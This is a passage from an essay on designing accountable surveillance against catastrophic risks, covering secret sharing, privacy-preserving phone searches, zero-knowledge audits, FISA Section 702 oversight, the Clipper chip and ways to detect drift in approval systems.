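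In *automated pattern discovery*, AI software searches the raw data inside a secure system and reports only the evidence of a threat, perhaps without names. Drexler also proposes that overseers be able to revoke permissions that officials abuse, and that the most sensitive actions require keys from several parties. His design for detecting domestic threats combines these controls. The AI may follow any clue, but it can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Substantial evidence gives them broader access, much as it would support a subpoena.

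Drexler intends this design to rule out mass surveillance. It would keep officials from seeing most of the data, but the AI would still need detailed information about a great many innocent people. Anyone who removed the filters would have much of what they needed for Bostrom's Panopticon, so the danger of turnkey totalitarianism would remain. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems will be more complex, with more ways to fail and more openings for attackers.

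### Splitting a key among three people

An official who promises to consult the approvers can break that promise. Encrypting the data and dividing the key among the approvers makes it much harder for the official to read the data without consulting them.

Using ordinary locks to require a minimum number of people soon becomes impractical as the group grows. Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open. No two groups can share such a lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, one for each group of five that excludes them.

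Shamir replaces the locks with arithmetic. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three approvers should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, in this case 3, and uses the line

*y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)*

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each approver receives the value of *y* at a different point:

- At *x* = 1, *y* is 10.
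- At *x* = 2, *y* is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- At *x* = 3, *y* is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The shares are therefore 10, 2 and 5. Any two points determine the line, and the secret is its value at *x* = 0. The first two approvers see *y* change from 10 to 2 in one step. That is −8, or 3 modulo 11, so they subtract 3 from 10 and get 7. The second and third approvers also find a slope of 3. They go back two steps from 2 and get −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. For the first and third, *y* changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

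The first approver knows only that *y* is 10 when *x* is 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and every other possible secret also has a matching slope. Since all the slopes were equally likely, so are all eleven secrets, and the approver has learned nothing about which is correct. The scheme uses remainders because ordinary whole numbers would reveal information about the secret. The second approver's share, which is the secret plus twice the slope, would be 13, so the approver could tell that the secret was odd.

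A real key has to be far longer, because anyone could guess a number between 0 and 10. To require three approvals, the designer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Higher thresholds need more complicated curves. The designer can also give some approvers more votes by giving them more shares.

The approvers can replace their shares without changing the secret. If the new slope is 5, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the first approver's old share, 10, and later the second approver's new share, 6, would incorrectly calculate the secret as 3. Replacing the shares protects the secret only if the approvers destroy the old ones, since any two old shares would still reveal it.

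Whoever combines two approvers' shares into the key can copy it and never needs to ask them again. Shamir's example is a machine that signs a company's cheques after three executives insert their cards. It creates the key temporarily and then destroys it, so the executives have to trust the machine. They also have to trust whoever made the shares, who knew the key from the beginning. A safer design would let the approvers use their shares jointly without anyone holding the whole key.

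### Finding one phone near three banks

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data to one another. Garfinkel illustrates it with a search for a phone that was near three robbed banks. The example resembles a 2010 case described in the ACLU's *Cell Tower Dumps*, in which the FBI searched for two bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits by asking phone companies for every number that had connected to towers near the banks.

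The FBI received about 150,000 numbers and found one phone that had been near all three banks at the right times. Its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI also had the numbers of about 149,999 other people, and without any procedure for holding it to account, outsiders could not tell whether it kept them or shared them. The 2014 paper that Garfinkel mentions was written in response to this problem. In it, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, present a way to find the phone without exposing everyone else. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, explain the procedure and make it faster. With three agencies, it works as follows:

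1. A repository stores the phone numbers from the three towers, each encrypted with all three agencies' keys. The encryption method, ElGamal, includes a random element, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears and nobody can spot a match.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own ElGamal layer and adds a layer of another kind of encryption, called Pohlig–Hellman, with a temporary key. The other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden from it.
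3. When all three have finished, only the Pohlig–Hellman layers remain. This method has no random element, so the same phone number now looks the same wherever it appears. The agencies can see which encrypted numbers are in all three sets, but not whose they are.
4. If there are only a few matches, the agencies remove the remaining layers from those numbers alone. If there are far more than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read the results. The agencies would then have to agree on a narrower warrant and start again.

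The procedure works because the agencies can add and remove layers of encryption in any order. Pohlig–Hellman encryption raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime number. For example, with the prime 23, raising 5 to the third power and the result to the fifth gives 19, as does using the fifth power first and then the third.

The original program took 116.2 minutes to search 150,000 records, and the improved one took 10.5. Either would be fast enough for a bank robbery investigation, which usually takes days. The procedure uses records that phone companies already hold and does not require key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of the keys to people's encrypted data.

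Segal and colleagues also designed a way to trace a suspect's contacts. If each person phones 30 others, a search that extends three calls from the suspect will cover about 27,000 people. Anyone who has rung the same pizza restaurant as the suspect is only two calls away. The method produces an encrypted list of everyone the search covers, and in tests it took less than two minutes to produce a list of 27,000 entries. The agencies can then compare this list with other encrypted lists and decrypt only the numbers that appear on all of them.

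Each agency has a veto under this design, so a single obstructive or unreachable agency can stop the search. Replacing one agency with a court or a civil liberties body would make the vetoes more independent.

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols* (2017), Feigenbaum and Ford respond to critics who say that governments will not pay for a system that can perform only one kind of search. They argue that it makes sense to start with an operation that agencies already use often and that researchers know how to do privately. Officials also cannot easily use a narrow system for something else, which is an advantage for anyone worried about turnkey totalitarianism.

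### Proving that officials followed the rule

Garfinkel also describes a conflict between security and accountability. The public may want to know how the authorities choose people to search, but publishing the exact method could help plotters avoid being searched. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this conflict by showing that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still does not know what colour either one is.

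Officials could use more elaborate proofs to show that they had followed an approved search rule. The approvers would first read the rule, and the officials would publish a cryptographic commitment to it. A commitment is a short string of characters that fixes the contents of something without revealing them, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. The officials would make a similar commitment to the data. Each time they selected someone for a search, they would publish a proof that applying the committed rule to the committed data had produced that result. If they had secretly added a journalist's name to the rule, they could not produce a valid proof.

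Garfinkel attributes this approach to the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, whose talk *Accountable Algorithms* explains that it can work even when all or part of the rule is secret. A 2016 blog post about the research, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, calls the aim "procedural regularity", meaning that officials announce a rule in advance and apply it consistently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can backdate and that the public can audit even when the records and the rules are secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends zero-knowledge audits to modern neural networks, which earlier methods did not cover. Such audits would matter if AI software were choosing whom to flag.

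Similar methods may help a state prove to weapons inspectors that it is keeping an agreement, without revealing military secrets. Trask and colleagues note that researchers who study how to verify nuclear warheads have begun to borrow ideas from cryptography.

These proofs cover only the searches that officials disclose, and an official who could read the data privately would not publish a proof. The system therefore has to record every use of the decryption keys, and officials must have no other way to read the data.

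People also disagree about whether the rule should be secret. Segal and colleagues argue that any process that uses private information about people who are not suspects should be open, so that citizens can read and challenge it, and that only the details of particular investigations should be secret. A proof that officials are following a secret rule would not satisfy them, because the public could not judge whether the rule was fair. But a published rule that listed every suspicious purchase would tell a plotter what to avoid. One compromise would be to publish the kinds of activity the authorities may look for and keep only the precise warning signs secret. Independent approvers could read those signs before the officials committed to them.

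### What cryptography cannot show

Cryptography can protect records and show how officials used them, but it cannot show that the records are complete. A digital signature can prove that a record came from a certain phone tower and that nobody has changed it since. This addresses what Bluemke and colleagues call the "edit problem", in which somebody alters information before passing it on. But a bank robber who left his phone at home would not appear in the tower's records. The agencies would find no match, and could still prove that they had followed the procedure. Chip attestations, which are signed reports by AI chips of the work they have done, would likewise miss any chip outside the scheme.

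Cryptography also cannot fix a bad rule. If the system that flagged 8 million innocent people had worked entirely on encrypted data, it would have flagged the same people. The other 99.9 per cent of the population would have benefited, because no officer would have seen their data. Even the search for the bank robbers could have identified a courier who had visited all three banks. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a company could analyse people's online activity with excellent privacy protection and still use the results to manipulate them.

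Approvers can also collude. Under the two-of-three rule, two dishonest approvers could secretly combine their shares, and the third might never find out. In the phone search, all three agencies would have to collude, but they could then decrypt every number. Feigenbaum and Ford report the objection that the agencies could decrypt everything without breaking the rules if a compliant court set the limit on matches high enough. They accept that this fairly describes how surveillance works now, but think citizens could come to demand better.

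Some critics also fear that officials will cite Feigenbaum and Ford's research as evidence that mass surveillance is harmless. Feigenbaum and Ford answer that governments will keep seeking private information anyway, so it is better to make the searches less intrusive. They add that one drawback of the rule of law is that a criminal will occasionally escape surveillance. Most people would probably accept this when the criminal is a bank robber. If a single plotter could kill 100 million people, governments would face much stronger pressure to abandon the limits on surveillance, and cryptography could not stop them from building another system without those limits.

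### Reviewing a dangerous idea

Encryption helps least when approvers have to understand the secret. The agencies looking for the bank robber only needed to know whether two encrypted numbers were the same. A panel reviewing an unfamiliar experiment may need to know how it works. This creates an information hazard, because the panel's members could then learn how to cause the disaster they are trying to prevent.

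One leak is enough to spread the idea, so the risk of a leak rises with the number of reviewers, as in the unilateralist's curse. The table assumes that each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the idea and a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the project, and that all these events are independent.

| Reviewers who must consent | Bad projects approved | Good projects blocked | Chance of a leak |
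|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

This extra risk matters less when many people already know the idea. If each member of a 20-person research team also has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is already 18 per cent, and five reviewers raise it to 22 per cent. If only one scientist knows, five reviewers raise it from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. The case for a small panel is therefore stronger when an idea is new and few people have heard of it.

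Reviewers can pose a risk even if they aren't malicious. Nielsen admits he is tempted to look for simple, catastrophic technologies just to prove they exist, though he thinks scientists should resist the temptation. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson on the appeal of nuclear weapons: "It is irresistible if you come to them as a scientist." The experts best qualified to judge a dangerous idea may also be the most curious to find out whether it works. Even a warning can attract people to a technology. According to Nielsen, early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people who wanted power to found what became leading AI companies.

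Software can sometimes screen for dangers that experts already know about. In cryptographic DNA screening, for instance, a supplier can check an order against a list of hazardous sequences without seeing the list. Such screening cannot identify dangers that nobody has thought to list, and a panel's judgement matters most in those cases.

A panel can limit how many dangerous details it learns by reviewing projects early. It may be able to judge a line of research from its aims before the laboratory starts, when nobody yet knows those details. It can then set points at which the researchers must stop and ask for approval again. Researchers who discover something dangerous between those points would still have to decide whom to tell.

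When someone has to read the details, the panel could show them to only two specialists from different institutions. The other members would see only the specialists' answers to fixed questions, such as how much harm an accident could do and how many laboratories could repeat the work. They could still weigh the benefits, the safety precautions and the interests of people who might be harmed. This would keep the risk of a leak near 2 per cent, but the panel would depend on the specialists' technical judgement. A summary can also reveal too much, as Zimmerman's bomb design showed.

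Under Drexler's approach, an AI reviewer could in principle read the proposal inside a secure system and release only a verdict. No human reviewer would then have to learn the idea, but nobody could check the AI's reasoning without reading the proposal. A panel could test the AI on dangerous proposals that experts already understand, although good results would be weaker evidence of how well it would judge a new kind of danger.

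If the panel explains why it rejected a project, the applicant learns where the danger lies. If it gives no reason, the applicant cannot correct a mistake, and the public cannot tell whether the panel is protecting it or suppressing inconvenient research. The panel could instead give its full reasons to one independent specialist, who would hear any appeal. One more person would then know the idea, but that seems a reasonable risk to take for a check on secret refusals.

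## Preventing abuse by the watchers

Cryptography can limit what officials see, but a later government may remove the limits. It would then have a ready-made system for repression, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism."

### A camera that needs a warrant

Bostrom explains the danger with a passage from a 2013 Cato Institute article by Julian Sanchez, then a research fellow at the libertarian think tank. A leak had recently revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two other libertarians, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, had defended the programme, partly by arguing that its critics could not cite a single abuse. In reply, Sanchez imagines a law that puts a camera in every home but lets officials switch it on only with a warrant. He argues that even if officials obeyed the law scrupulously for years, the cameras would be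 hard to remove and would be "too potent a tool of control" in the hands of anyone acting from panic, malice or misguided confidence in their own judgement.

Past good behaviour therefore offers limited reassurance. If such people had a 1 per cent chance of taking control each year, they would have a nearly 40 per cent chance of doing so within 50 years. Misguided confidence may be the hardest of the three motives to guard against, because the officials would sincerely tell the approvers that they were protecting the public.

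A ruler also needs people to operate the system, and officers who refuse to take part can obstruct him even without a formal veto. Automation weakens this check. In a note, Bostrom imagines a centralized AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance.

### Building a system and leaving it off

Bostrom's idea of building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it largely unused could mean several things.

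| What exists in advance | Delay before monitoring starts | What a new ruler inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that record, with the recordings sealed | None | A working system and a record of everyone's past |
| Installed cameras, switched off | Minutes or hours | A working system |
| Cameras in warehouses | Days or weeks | Equipment that officials still have to hand out |

Keeping the cameras in warehouses gives the public the most warning, since nobody could distribute billions of them secretly. But in Bostrom's worst case the authorities have only hours to respond to a dangerous discovery. A designer could compromise by installing cameras only around the laboratories and suppliers that seem most dangerous.

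Outsiders can also target monitoring equipment that is on standby. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated interception software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and tapped more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had included the software for lawful wiretaps by the authorities, but Vodafone was not using it. A rule requiring several parties to consent would not have stopped the intruders unless the software had been physically unable to run without their consent.

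Nobody could be sure that an unused system worked, either. The operators could stage plots to see whether it missed any, but to measure false alarms they would have to watch ordinary people. They could watch volunteers instead, but volunteers might behave differently from everyone else.

Designers could guard against two of the three failures that Bostrom acknowledges in well-intentioned projects. To prevent people from subverting the system while building it, the approvers would need their own inspectors on the project from the start. A vote on the finished system would come too late to reveal a hidden way to bypass the approvers. To address flaws that appear only in use, designers could make permission expire and require a new review before renewing it.

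Stopping others from copying the system without its safeguards is harder, because the approvers control only the original. Another government could buy similar cameras and leave out the consent rule, which would make its system cheaper and faster. Keeping the design secret might delay this, but it would also prevent the public from checking the safeguards.

### Would an early project forestall a worse one?

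Bostrom replies that even a risky project might reduce the overall danger of totalitarianism, because a careful system begun in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a more dangerous one in a crisis.

This depends on how likely the crisis is and how often the early project would forestall the later one. Let *x* be the chance that, without an early project, a government builds a hasty system and someone uses it for repression. If the early system has a chance *r* of being used for repression and a chance *m* of forestalling the hasty one, the total risk becomes

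*r + (1 − r) × (1 − m) × x*

The early project helps only if this total is less than *x*. The table assumes that half of all hasty systems would end in repression.

| Chance of a hasty system without the early project | Risk of repression without the early project | Highest acceptable *r* if it always forestalls the hasty system | Highest acceptable *r* if it does so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
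| 10% | 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 45% | 45% | 29% |

Bostrom's reply is therefore persuasive if a crisis is almost certain. Someone who shares Hanson's doubts about extreme scenarios would demand a very safe system, and nobody knows how to estimate *r* to within a few percentage points.

American history offers a rough example of a careful surveillance system failing to prevent a hasty one after a crisis. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, in relative calm, after a Senate investigation had exposed decades of illegal spying. The act required the government to get a special court's consent for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without that court's approval.

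The act still gave critics a legal standard for judging the secret programme. The government brought the programme under the court's supervision in 2007, and in 2008 Congress created a looser legal basis for this kind of surveillance. Bostrom could answer that officials would have less reason to bypass his system because it would be far more capable than the 1978 one. That capability would also make it more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

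### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption system that investigators could unlock only with the consent of two agencies. It used the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to scramble telephone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would hold one, and a division of the Treasury would hold the other. Neither part would work alone, so an investigator with legal authority for a wiretap would need both.

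The two agencies belonged to different departments but answered to the same president. A president who wanted to eavesdrop on a political opponent would have had to pressure two sets of officials, but he could have dismissed the heads of both departments. Giving one part of each key to a body outside the executive branch would have made the check more independent.

The split also protected a key only until investigators received it. They could then use the key to unlock any recorded call made on that telephone's chip. The government promised safeguards to limit investigators to the period their legal order covered, but the public had to trust those safeguards.

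The NSA kept the encryption method secret, which made outsiders more suspicious. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that could let someone use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the telephones, since they could get encryption without a government key, and foreign customers had no reason to want telephones that American officials could unlock. The plan was effectively dead by 1996.

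The Clipper chip is good evidence that splitting a key between two agencies of the same government does not win public trust. But so few people used the chip that its history doesn't show whether the agencies would have refused an improper request.

### A court that meets in secret

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created by the 1978 act, has a much longer record. Its judges usually hear only from the government, and in secret. A judge reviews individual applications to wiretap particular people in the United States. Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, covers the communications of foreigners abroad. Under this section, the court instead approves the categories of intelligence that the government may collect and its procedures for choosing targets, for up to a year at a time, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.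 The government then picks the targets itself. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that they number in the hundreds of thousands each year.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that over three months the judges had required substantive changes to 24 per cent of the matters before them. Later reports from the federal courts' administrative office counted changes and refusals more fully. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 entirely.

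The judges were therefore doing more than the number of refusals suggested. But these figures don't show how many approvals were mistakes, and the judges depended on the applicants for most of the facts. The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Locke Step argues in the newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that this case supports requiring a judge's approval. Investigators could count the errors because officials had made sworn statements, and an FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty. The argument seems right, although the approval process exposed the abuse without preventing it.

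Sanchez had cited earlier examples in his reply to Pilon and Epstein. The inspector general had found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain phone records. Officials had made false statements to phone companies and to the court, and had improperly obtained journalists' records. When the FBI discovered the problems internally, superiors tried to conceal them. Sanchez added that secrecy makes the absence of known abuses poor evidence that none occurred, since the public did not learn of many earlier abuses for decades.

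### Searches that nobody counted

Messages collected under Section 702 include Americans' conversations with foreign targets, and the FBI can search them for a particular American without a warrant. Locke Step cites a court's count of more than 278,000 improper searches, from an opinion written in April 2022 and unsealed a year later. These included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

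Some flaws in safeguards appear only in use. A 2024 law required officials to get approval, write justifications and keep records for searches of Americans' communications. On 17 March 2026 the court ruled that search filters were letting analysts reach those communications without following these rules, because narrowing a set of results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person. The judges ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved the programme for another year. The ruling is secret, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes press reports of its contents.

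Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet reported that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans were compliant. The inspector general had put the figure at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that auditors could not review searches that agencies had never logged as searches, and that the annual count could also omit them. Suppose an agency logs 10,000 searches, of which 98.9 per cent are proper, and makes another 2,000 improper searches through an unlogged filter. Auditors would correctly report 98.9 per cent compliance for the logged searches, but compliance across all 12,000 would be about 82 per cent.

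Even a genuine compliance rate of 98.9 per cent would be a problem in a much larger system. At that rate, if officials searched the records of 8 million people flagged by software, about 88,000 searches would break the rules.

### When Congress withholds consent

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, so the programme also needs legislators' consent from time to time. In June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June. The immediate cause was a dispute over Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, which had little to do with the programme's merits.

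Collection continued anyway, because the law lets the agencies keep using an existing court approval until it expires, in this case on 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. A refusal by Congress to renew the law can therefore take about nine months to have any effect. The delay prevents a quarrel over an appointment from suddenly ending the surveillance, but it also prevents Congress from stopping an abuse quickly by withholding renewal. A designer could allow a short grace period after an ordinary lapse and let approvers suspend the system at once when they find a serious violation.

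In April the House passed a bill to renew the programme until 2029. It would require FBI lawyers to approve every FBI search for an American, require monthly reviews of those searches, and set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted 52–47 against taking it up. Reformers wanted to require a warrant, so that a judge would have to approve each search beforehand. By 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Opponents of that plan said it would deny legislators a separate vote on warrants.

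The American experience suggests that judges should approve individual searches as well as general rules, and that someone outside the agency should decide what counts as a search. It is an imperfect guide to a system like the Panopticon, because the court and Congress oversee a programme aimed at foreigners, and the public cannot check how many attacks the programme has prevented or how many abuses the need for approval has deterred.

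### Inspectors and public records

An outside oversight body can read secret documents and question officials, but its power depends on how well it is protected from the government it oversees. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warned in 2023 that Section 702 posed significant risks. In *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, Tuccille (2026) reports that the board's status was uncertain by June 2026 because of litigation over the Trump administration's dismissal of its Democratic members. Internal auditors are even weaker. In October 2025 the inspector general found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and that the bureau was merging it into another division.

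The law could suspend the surveillance automatically whenever the oversight body had too few members or too little money to work. Officials would then have a reason to keep the body functioning. Someone planning an attack could exploit the rule by disabling the overseers, so the law would need to name substitutes in advance.

Public audit records allow journalists, courts and political opponents to look for abuses that an oversight body has missed, and the records can outlast that body. But the agency being overseen usually decides what to release and when. The Cato Institute sued in 2024 for FBI records of violations of surveillance safeguards. According to Tuccille, the FBI identified 39,650 potentially relevant pages and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026. At 128 pages a month, releasing them all would take nearly 26 years. Officials also had until 13 September to publish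 the March court ruling or a summary, but two senators complained in late October that officials had released neither.

The court could avoid such delays by publishing its own summary when the deadline passed. Tamper-proof records would still omit any search that nobody logged, so the law could require the software to record every time someone opened a message, whatever the agency called the action.

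Publishing more information is not always enough to prevent abuse. In their collection of academic studies, *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* (2022), Viola and Laidler challenge the common belief that transparency can prevent the harms of surveillance and restore trust. They argue that its effects depend on who already has power, that it can become a tool of social control, and that mistrust sometimes protects freedom better. Citizens who learn of an abuse still need a way to stop it, such as a court that will hear their case.

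### Letting citizens watch the watchers

David Brin proposed a more radical remedy in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He thought surveillance would probably spread no matter what people did, so he argued that citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watched them.

An online essay, also called *The Transparent Society*, applies this to the vulnerable world hypothesis. If someone discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common equipment, biotechnology workers could watch one another for warning signs, such as a colleague who had studied the method and went to the laboratory at three in the morning. They might stop an attack even if no government had recognized the threat. Open access to the cameras would also make it harder for police and politicians to hide abuses.

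In a 2008 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who asks for a citizen's identification can use it to search police databases, create a record or put the citizen on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Surveillance can therefore widen the gap in power even when each side learns the same facts about the other.

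Readers of the online essay raised similar objections. One asked how much it would help to watch the police when the police still had all the guns. Another thought that equal access to data would not mean equal ability to analyse it, and that majorities could still oppress minorities in full view. A third expected governments to implement only part of the plan, leaving ordinary people exposed while citing national security to protect the powerful. The author replied that a partial version would be a different proposal and that society should then undo it entirely. But those who had kept their privacy would have little reason to give up their advantage.

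Mutual transparency also conflicts with other safeguards, such as the secrecy that approvers sometimes need to protect them from bribery and threats. The essay cites a related argument from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that if people can prove how they voted, others can pay or punish them for it. Transparency can also create an information hazard, because a camera that let everyone watch for the species-ending virus might also teach viewers how to make it.

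Citizens could help watch for abuse if officials became more visible while the public kept its privacy. Cameras in police interview rooms, for example, could upload recordings directly to an independent archive that the police could not edit. This would work best for conduct that an ordinary person can recognize as abusive. Someone watching an official type would be unlikely to notice an improper computer search, for example.

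### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" is a goal rather than a particular method. Such surveillance would prevent catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. "Beneficial" would include freedom of action, many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology.

Nielsen finds some encouragement in existing systems. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet he is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals. He does not propose these organizations as models, but he wants to know why they have, it seems, done so little harm, and whether designers could prevent the harms that do occur.

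Their apparent restraint is hard to interpret because secret abuses may take decades to emerge. Apple also cannot imprison its customers. The restraint may come more from courts, competitors and a free press than from the technology's design. If so, the same technology could be much more dangerous in a country without those checks.

Nielsen says that developing such a system would require extensive work beyond his notes. He does not specify who would decide whether surveillance was beneficial, which kinds of privacy people would lose, or what evidence would count as a guarantee. He also refers to "most" science without saying who would choose the exceptions. Comparing liberties with those people "today enjoy" is difficult too, because liberties differ greatly between countries. If reviewers compared each year only with the last, a system could pass every review while liberty slowly declined.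 They would need a fixed standard, such as a written list of activities that the system may never restrict.

A guarantee would also have to survive a change of government. Mathematicians can prove that software follows a rule, but not that a future legislature will keep it. Nielsen's goal may be more useful as a way to reject bad designs. If nobody can explain how a system would protect people from a hostile ruler, its builders have not yet shown that it is beneficial.

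### Signs of drift

Most abuses of a surveillance system will probably be less dramatic than a tyrant taking control of it. Officials may keep finding reasonable new uses for the system until it bears little resemblance to the one the approvers accepted.

**Widening purposes.** Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes privacy advocates who say that Congress enacted Section 702 as a temporary counterterrorism power, but that agencies increasingly use it against drugs and cyberattacks. In NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), a former NSA lawyer cites some of the same uses as successes, including tracing fentanyl's precursor chemicals to China and responding to ransomware. New uses may be worthwhile, but the approvers should have to agree to each one.

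Purposes can also widen without any change in the law's wording. Sanchez (2013), in *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, told senators that he saw a pattern across several kinds of intelligence work, beginning with powers that the public understood to be limited when Congress granted them. In the bulk collection of phone records, for example, the law allowed the FBI to demand records "relevant to an investigation", and officials argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because some of them would probably matter to a future investigation. Approvers should regularly compare what the system does with what officials said it would do when they first asked for permission, so that they notice this kind of widening.

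Temporary and emergency powers can become routine. The secret orders for bulk phone records lasted only about three months each, but the court renewed them repeatedly for years. Approvers should count how often officials renew a temporary measure and track what share of all monitoring takes place under emergency rules. If that share rises from 2 per cent to 30 per cent in a few years, either the world has become much more dangerous or officials are using emergency rules to avoid the normal procedure.

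Tuccille cites a "dramatic spike" in 2025 in warrantless searches involving journalists and American political and religious organizations. The increase could have an innocent explanation, but it deserves an immediate outside review. Late reports, shrinking audit offices and new tools whose use nobody counts deserve the same.

**Support can depend on who is in power.** In 2024 Trump urged Congress to "KILL FISA", but by March 2026 he wanted to extend Section 702 unchanged. NEPM describes how Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, voted for renewal in 2024 and opposed it in 2026, while Darrell Issa, a Republican, went from opposing it to supporting it. Both could have had good reasons, since Congress had changed the rules and a different administration was applying them. But approvers who trust a system only while their allies run it have not solved Sanchez's problem. One precaution would be to delay any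 expansion until after the next election, so that nobody voting for it could be sure who would use it first.

When approvers stop refusing or changing requests, they may have stopped reading them carefully, or the requests may have improved because officials have learned what the approvers will accept. If approvers usually refuse 5 per cent of requests, the probability of 60 approvals in a row is only about 5 per cent. For a panel that almost never refuses anything, changes to requests are a better signal. The surveillance court modified about 24 per cent of applications in 2017. At that rate, the probability of 11 consecutive applications without a modification is about 5 per cent. Auditors could test whether approvers are reading carefully by submitting a few fictitious requests that clearly fall outside the agreed purpose and seeing whether anyone objects.

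## Making a refusal bind those outside the scheme

Approvers, however careful, have no power over a project whose owner never asks for their approval. The owner might be a hidden laboratory or a government that has refused to join the scheme. To stop such a project, somebody has to detect it, verify what it is, decide to act, and intervene successfully.

### From a warning to a stopped project

The project continues if any of these steps fails. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them succeed only 66 per cent of the time. If governments could agree to act only half the time, that figure would fall to 36 per cent, and perfect detection would raise it only to about 40 per cent.

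The steps also take time, which gives inspectors more chances to discover a secret project. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it in any month. If the project takes a year, their chance of discovering it by the end is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent. But they have to discover it early enough for somebody to respond, so the time they have is the length of the project minus the time needed to respond.

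| Length of project | Discovered before completion | Stopped if the response takes 1 month | Stopped if it takes 3 months | Stopped if it takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 49% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 74% | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| 12 months | 93% | 91% | 87% | 74% |

If the response took six months, inspectors would discover a six-month project 74 per cent of the time, but the response would always come too late to stop it. Governments can shorten the response by agreeing in advance what counts as a violation and what will follow. They can also spend less time on verification, but that makes them more likely to act on a false alarm.

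### When one state stays out

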